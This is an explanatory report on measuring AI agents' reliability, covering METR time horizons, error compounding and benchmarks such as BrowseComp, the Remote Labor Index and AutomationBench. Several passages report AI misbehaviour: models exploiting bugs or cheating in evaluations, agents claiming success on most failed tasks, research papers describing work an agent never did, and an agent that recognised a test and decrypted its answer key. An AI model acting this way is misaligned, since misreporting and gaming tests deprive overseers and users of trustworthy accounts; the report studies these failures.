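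P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r) − p · f)ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 100 steps, repairing half of its mistakes raises its chance of finishing from 36.6% to 60.6%. Repairing nine out of ten raises it to 90.5%, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many mistakes. But if the agent also spoils one correct step in 200, the chance drops to 55%. In the Data Agent Benchmark, for example, an irrelevant hint made an agent abandon a correct answer.

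Agents have become better at recovering from their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with those of a newer one, and found that the newer agent adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating them. Agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback, where mistakes are hardest to notice.

### How METR measures a time horizon

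Real work doesn't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. The version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228.
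2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Where there are no reliable times, use an estimate.
3. Run the agent six times on each task.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. Find the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons.

The curve has the form

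S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an insider might need much less time. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

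METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every 131 days counting only models since 2023.

### Why the 80% horizon should be a third of the 50% horizon

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life:

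S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and take logarithms:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8³ = 0.512, or about 50%. By the same reasoning, the tasks it can complete 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time. An agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

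Ord's prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, but not for later models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
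|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

If Opus 4.6 failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be almost four hours. It fails more often on short tasks than a constant rate would imply, given how well it does on long ones.

### What the gap means

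One explanation is that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at 42 minutes and to 50% at about 3.6 hours, a ratio of 0.19 between the two times, although its failure rate is constant within every task. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this explanation. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

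The other explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has got through the early decisions has understood the problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord adopted this view in 2026 and abandoned the assumption of a constant rate. But Zhao proved that the curve alone cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can tasks whose failure rates rise.

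Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a comparable two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. Requiring four successes in a row should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.4. A falling failure rate would have cut it by a factor of more than four, so this result suggests that the rate rises during a task.

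Zhao also found evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models on METR's original tasks, but on the newer set the result depended on the source of the human times. The analysis assumes that long tasks behave like longer versions of short ones, and these data cannot be used to test that. On present evidence, differences between tasks are the safer explanation for the gap.

People's success also falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's first study, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would leave 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but this is a mistake, because each doubling of the length squares the success rate.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord notes that averaging over people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

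### How noisy the horizons are

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five.

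The estimated time horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor would also leave the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons unchanged, so that ratio is more trustworthy than either horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six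 times shorter than 50% horizons across many AI models, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times shorter.

Cheating also makes time horizons uncertain. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how the testers counted runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke the rules.

### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

A more direct way to study how errors compound is to vary the length of one simple task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from errors in carrying out the steps.

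Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for Qwen3-32B, the best of these open models. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen simply because the conversation was getting longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length did matter, but accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest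 that a model trained to continue text treats a record full of mistakes as a pattern to continue.

Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. They could also do far more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5's errors came at a constant rate, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps would mean about one error in 3,000 steps.

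Leading models in 2026 also reason before they answer, so they probably no longer have this form of the problem, but the experiment covers only models up to 2025. Adding numbers is much simpler than research, where an early mistake can determine what the agent looks for next. Newer models can still pick up bad behaviour from their context window. In Vaid's experiments, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna were far more likely to cheat after seeing that a teammate had cheated and the cheat had been accepted. Mistakes may also be harder for an agent to trace if compaction removes its early reasoning.

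### METR's November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks. The models' abilities were still growing exponentially on work that a program can check.

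METR also tested judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task probably used the collection of rated conceptual arguments that METR had used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

However, the models were getting better at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". This rating and the finding that no design was useful can both be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR's researchers to adopt in their own work. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

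### Tasks that no program can check

The repair formula suggests one reason for the difference. A coding agent can run its code and see it fail, while an agent that designs a useless test or joins the wrong two database records may get no error message. Suppose both agents have a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If the coding agent repairs 90% of its mistakes and the other agent repairs only 20%, their chances of success are about 90% and 45%. Training widens the difference, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the answer.

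METR's main test suite also leaves out some difficulties of real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR as saying that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of limited resources, and rarely penalize mistakes. An agent that can try again after breaking something in a test may not get that chance in a company's live database. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

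Data from inside AI companies shows how far this carries over to everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks for its own researchers without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are lower than METR's horizons would suggest, but they rose quickly. They also decline slowly with length. Under Ord's model, doubling the length should have cut October's 46% to 21% (its square), but the rate fell only to 35%. The type of task mattered more than its length, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

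*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the 80% horizon on such internal tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating METR's trend from general test scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR measures human time using testers who are new to each project, while the companies' researchers already know theirs.

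Some tasks remain hard for agents even when a program can check the results. In July, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. A program can measure the speed exactly, but finding an improvement takes original ideas, and human contributors had spent most of their time on ones that failed. Given up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of only about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% speedup. The agents were good value on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones, so their difficulty with long, open-ended work cannot come only from a lack of feedback.

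## What tests of search and paid work show

Leading agents now answer more than 90% of the questions in BrowseComp, the best-known test of web search. On a set of real freelance projects, however, the best agent matches the original professional's work less than half the time. Scores on both kinds of test have risen quickly.

### BrowseComp and GAIA

Mialon and colleagues introduced GAIA, an early test of general assistants, in 2023. Its 466 questions require reasoning, browsing and other tool use, and people find them tedious but not especially hard. People answered 92% of them correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15% correctly.

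BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is hard for people too. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes a test of 1,266 questions with short, easily verified answers, and reports that the test's makers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research could not solve them. One published example asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man, which could take hours to find but takes minutes to check.

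OpenAI's original paper, *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also tested people, who worked without AI help on questions they had not written. They gave up on 71% of the questions after two hours and answered 86% of the rest correctly, so they solved about a quarter of the test. GPT-4o solved 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, while Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to search, solved 51.5%.

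By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points from chance alone, so the test can no longer distinguish the leading models. A perfect score may not be possible, because the clues are sometimes vague enough to fit more than one answer.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

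Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions covering expert knowledge in many subjects. Developers often test the same model on the exam with and without tools. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's tests. The other figures come from Vellum, a software company that republished Anthropic's results.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
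|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |

Tools eliminated only about one in ten of Fable 5.1's errors. Lookup alone may have helped even less, because the tools in the Mythos Preview test also included running code and compacting the context. But the exam's makers looked for questions that a quick web search cannot answer, so these results understate how much lookup helps with ordinary questions.

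Most of the progress on this exam has come from better models rather than from tools. Fable 5.1 without tools scores more than twice the 26.6% that Deep Research scored with tools in February 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. That is 9.2 points higher than Fable 5.1 with tools, whereas adding tools to Fable 5.1 had raised its score by less than half that much.

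### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much paid remote work AI agents can do from start to finish. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, any input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

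An agent receives the brief and the files. People then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The graders' overall judgements agreed more than 94% of the time.

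The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better harnesses probably explain part of this rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. There were no results for older models in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models themselves.

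Human grading mattered a great deal. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety had adjusted an automated judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could track relative progress but couldn't measure how much work the agents could do.

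Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the time horizons METR calculates for software tasks don't apply to this mixture of work. Some digital art that would take a person hours took agents minutes, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The index also leaves out some difficulties of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with the client, so agents never had to ask about an unclear brief or respond when a client changed their mind.

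### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether agents can do its own staff's jobs. It began in February 2026 with three tasks, which it describes in *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the agents failed all of them.

A larger trial followed in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

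In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it sets for employees, with 100% meaning that it could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that the models completed 65% of the tasks. The requirements they met may also have been the easier ones.

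Some of the failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but crammed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. Agents did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined.

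Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

This is a small trial at one organisation, whose staff also set the standard. Its design tends to lower scores, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

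### AutomationBench

AutomationBench is closer to the problem of combining several repositories. Zapier, a company that connects business applications, built it from simulated companies with customer records, spreadsheets, calendars and inboxes. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a user asks the agent to mark the Meridian Corp deal as won and notify the right team. The agent has to:

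1. Pick the right deal from three customers with nearly identical names.
2. Convert €120,000 into dollars at the latest exchange rate in a spreadsheet that also contains an old one.
3. Find the customer's current tier, which has changed from "Mid-Market" to "Enterprise".
4. Find the email that explains which team to notify for each tier.
5. Check the customer's parent company for urgent support cases, and notify the support team if there are any.

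A program then checks the simulated company's records rather than the agent's account of what it did. In this example, the agent must pass all six checks, three of which confirm that it did not email the wrong teams.

Scores have risen quickly here too. In September, OpenAI reported 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Fable 5.2 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On Zapier's leaderboard, the top score by department ranges from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

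Many agents also don't detect their own failures. In one analysis of older models, GPT-5.4 reported success in 84% of the tasks it failed, and a Gemini model did so in 91%. An employer who relied on these reports would miss most of the failures.

### Why search scores are higher than job scores

An agent answering a BrowseComp question can check its answer against the clues. If a candidate doesn't fit one of them, the agent can reject it and keep searching, and a hundred useless searches don't affect the score if the final answer is right. But mistakes in a job often stay in the finished work. An email sent to the wrong team can't be unsent, and a badly designed experiment may produce results that look reasonable.

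Jobs also have requirements that nobody writes into the request. The agent in the Meridian example has to discover that a routing policy exists, and Epoch's designers know what makes a chart too cluttered without consulting a list of rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits Epoch's results.

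The percentages are not comparable. People solved about a quarter of BrowseComp, so a score of 91.5% is far above human performance under those conditions. On the Remote Labor Index, agents have to match a professional's work. An agent could be better than nearly everyone at finding obscure facts and still be worse at animation than a professional animator.

Much of the Remote Labor Index requires little or no searching, so its scores are weak evidence of how well agents look things up. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, includes more search work. One of its finance tasks requires the agent to find facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law at launch. GDPx grades tasks in these two fields as all-or-nothing, which hides partial progress.

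*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best overall score on GDPx rose from 12% at launch to 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Low scores on a new test are weak evidence of a lasting limit, because test makers often choose tasks that current models cannot do, as BrowseComp's makers did.

Agents can also be useful long before they can do a whole job. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Even so, AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

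### Leaked answers

An agent with web access may find a test's answers instead of working them out. Test questions are quoted in research papers and blog posts, which search engines index. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026), Anthropic described nine BrowseComp questions for which the agent came across a leaked answer. In two other cases, the agent suspected it was taking a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key.

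The leaks Anthropic found involved eleven questions, less than 1% of BrowseComp, so they cannot explain scores above 90%. But more answers may leak as people discuss the test, and better search agents are more likely to find them. Answers can also enter a model's training data, and records of its searches would not reveal this.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions. A model also reads the agent's trajectories, and Anthropic marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from such a site. These checks catch only leaks from sites on the block list or leaks that the reviewing model detects. In BrowseComp-Plus, agents search a fixed collection of documents, so they cannot reach answers leaked on the web. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and none of its project descriptions can be found through a search engine.

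### Differences between test set-ups

Many published comparisons are less precise than they look. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* used 120 BrowseComp questions to save money, and kept only 60 of them for validation. With 60 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used a random sample of 200, which reduces the margin to 6 or 7 points.

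Safety filters also make scores harder to compare, because developers can count a refusal as a failure, exclude the question or pass the task to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in an independent test in which it refused 9% of the questions. Anthropic's own figure without tools was 57.8%. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but Opus 5 handled about 40% of the tasks after Fable's filters refused a step. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a comparison on Agents' Last Exam in which GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's only 113.

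Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. ShellBench tests agents on everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but worse in Claude Code, which Fable's maker built. A single attempt can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

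### Short answers as a stand-in for research

OpenAI compared BrowseComp to programming contests, which measure a useful skill without covering everything a programmer does. Short answers make grading easy and consistent. But a researcher also has to choose a worthwhile question, design a way to answer it, and report honestly what the evidence supports.

A Carnegie Mellon University test came closer to this kind of work. Inc. Russia reports that specialists from US national laboratories chose 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and that nine models each wrote a paper on every problem. The agents had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all of the specialists' conditions, and about 114 failed checks of scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the agent had not done. Some gave figures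 that contradicted the agent's own logs. A grader that only compared final answers with a key would miss these faults.

GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity checks, but it also judged them, so it may have favoured its own work. Scientists who reviewed its verdicts agreed with it on research direction in every case, but on scientific quality in only about two-thirds. Working longer did not produce better papers. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did poorly.

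## Whether abilities that depend on outside tools count

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, even though the weights stayed the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in the card game Hanabi, where language models failed to cooperate until they had explicit steps for reasoning and verification. Anyone who calls a system general therefore has to say whether they are judging the model alone or the model with its harness, tools and repositories. The choice matters most for memory, because a store of notes can keep growing during use while the weights stay fixed.

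### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

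| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

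These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed no later model, and some scores would probably be higher today. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). Hendrycks and colleagues relate that skill to ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved using its maker's memory features.

The zero for memory storage depends partly on the test rules. In one test, the tester teaches the system an invented cipher, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks it in a new session to encrypt a message. The tester must turn off external tools, such as internet search. If testers treat a note store as an external tool, an agent that remembers only through its notes will score zero.

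### A score that penalises gaps

A total can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with nothing for memory storage and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where each s is an ability's score from 0 to 100. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down more, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product). The final score is the average of AGI_p for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

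Fourati also considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average is 61%, only 3 points above the 58% that Fourati uses for GPT-5, but its coherence score under the formula is about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. Whether notes count as memory could therefore affect the coherence score more than years of progress in the other abilities.

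Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, and the choice of number affects the result. Using 1 out of 100 would raise GPT-5's score from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, but there is no reason to expect percentages on such different scales to match.

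### The "capability contortions" argument

Hendrycks and colleagues think that current systems use their strengths to cover for their weaknesses, and call these workarounds "capability contortions". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general intelligence must reliably recall what it knows and keep learning from experience.
2. Without tools, current models do neither. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations and 0 out of 10 for memory storage.
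3. Retrieval makes up for unreliable recall.
4. Long context windows make up for missing memory.
5. Neither is a real substitute. Long contexts are expensive and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, while retrieval mainly fetches facts from a database.
6. Scores that depend on these workarounds therefore hide the deficits and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

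The claim that retrieval compensates for poor recall is only partly right. Retrieval does help with facts that a model saw in training and recalls badly, but it also supplies private and recent information, which even a person with a perfect memory would have to look up. Some newer models also rarely guess when they don't know a fact, as Gemini 4 Argon's results on AA-Omniscience show. But Hendrycks and colleagues use a different test, and a model that declines to answer still hasn't remembered the fact.

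Long contexts were a common substitute for memory in 2025, but agents can now also keep notes and search their earlier context windows. These stores can hold far more than a context window, which weakens the objection about scale. It is less clear that they count as learning. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) objects that GPT-6 Astra discards the notation it invents for a task instead of building on it in later ones. But a harness could save that notation, so this may not be a limit of the model.

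Whether the workarounds hide anything depends on what a reader wants to learn from the score. A score earned with tools gives an employer a fair idea of what the system can do with those tools. It misleads someone who expects the model to do as well without them, or to handle a job that needs more information than its notes can hold. Hendrycks and colleagues identify a real risk, but measuring the size of the hidden deficit would require running the same ten tests with and without tools, and they published only one score per model.

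### The notebook as part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press the rotation button to find out whether a shape will fit. Choosing and pressing the button takes about 0.3 seconds, while rotating the shape mentally takes about a second.

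They extend this argument to memory with two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before opening the notebook, just as Inga did before recalling the address. They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's memory, and an agent's notes have more of them than a web search does:

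| Feature of Otto's notebook | An agent's own notes | A web search |
|---|---|---|
| Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes, if the harness loads the notes at every step; doubtful if the model must decide to look | Usually not, because the model decides when to search |
| The information is easily available | Yes, while the store is connected and the agent can find the right note | Only if the query and the search engine are good enough |
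| Otto automatically accepts what it says | Often, even when a note is out of date | It shouldn't, because pages can be false |
| Otto consciously accepted the information earlier, and it is there for that reason | The agent wrote the notes, but may not be conscious of anything | No |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They expected the internet to lack several of the features for most people, but thought some files on a person's own computer might qualify.

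The same notes can count in one harness but not in another, depending on whether the model uses them. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) observes that a fast store makes information available, but the agent's loop determines whether the model regularly consults and accepts it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with an indexed file store as a new cognitive system only if the model uses the store. If the model ignores the index and answers from its weights, it has the same limits as it would without the store.

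An agent that believed every page it found would meet the requirement of automatic acceptance, but it would do poor research. As an agent weighs its search results more carefully, those results become less like Otto's notebook.

One objection is that real mental abilities go everywhere with their owner, whereas someone could take Otto's notebook away. Clark and Chalmers reply that people also lose abilities when asleep or drunk, and that reliable access is enough. This reply works for a product that always comes with its note store, but less well for a bare model, which customers run in many harnesses, some with no store.

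Other philosophers deny that notebooks and memories are the same kind of thing. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that marks on paper have meaning only because people interpret them, while thoughts have meaning of their own. Robert Rupert points out that human memory has features a notebook lacks, such as old associations that interfere with learning new ones. Rupert's objection matters more here, because Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on people. Otto's case concerns a fact, so it leaves open whether a notebook could hold a skill that nobody can fully write down.

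### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which can belong to a coordinated pool of systems rather than to a single mind. In Drexler's model, called Comprehensive AI Services, AI systems perform tasks for clients, including developing new services. Drexler would be inclined to call the pool general, high-level AI if it could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, hold general conversations about AI tasks, design spacecraft and automate the development of better AI. On this view, an agent that writes and saves a program for an unfamiliar job has added a capability to the system, even though its weights haven't changed.

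Later work on agents gives this view some support. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of memory, skills and harnesses, concludes that many of the largest gains in reliability come without changing the underlying model. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, better models have raised scores more than tools have.

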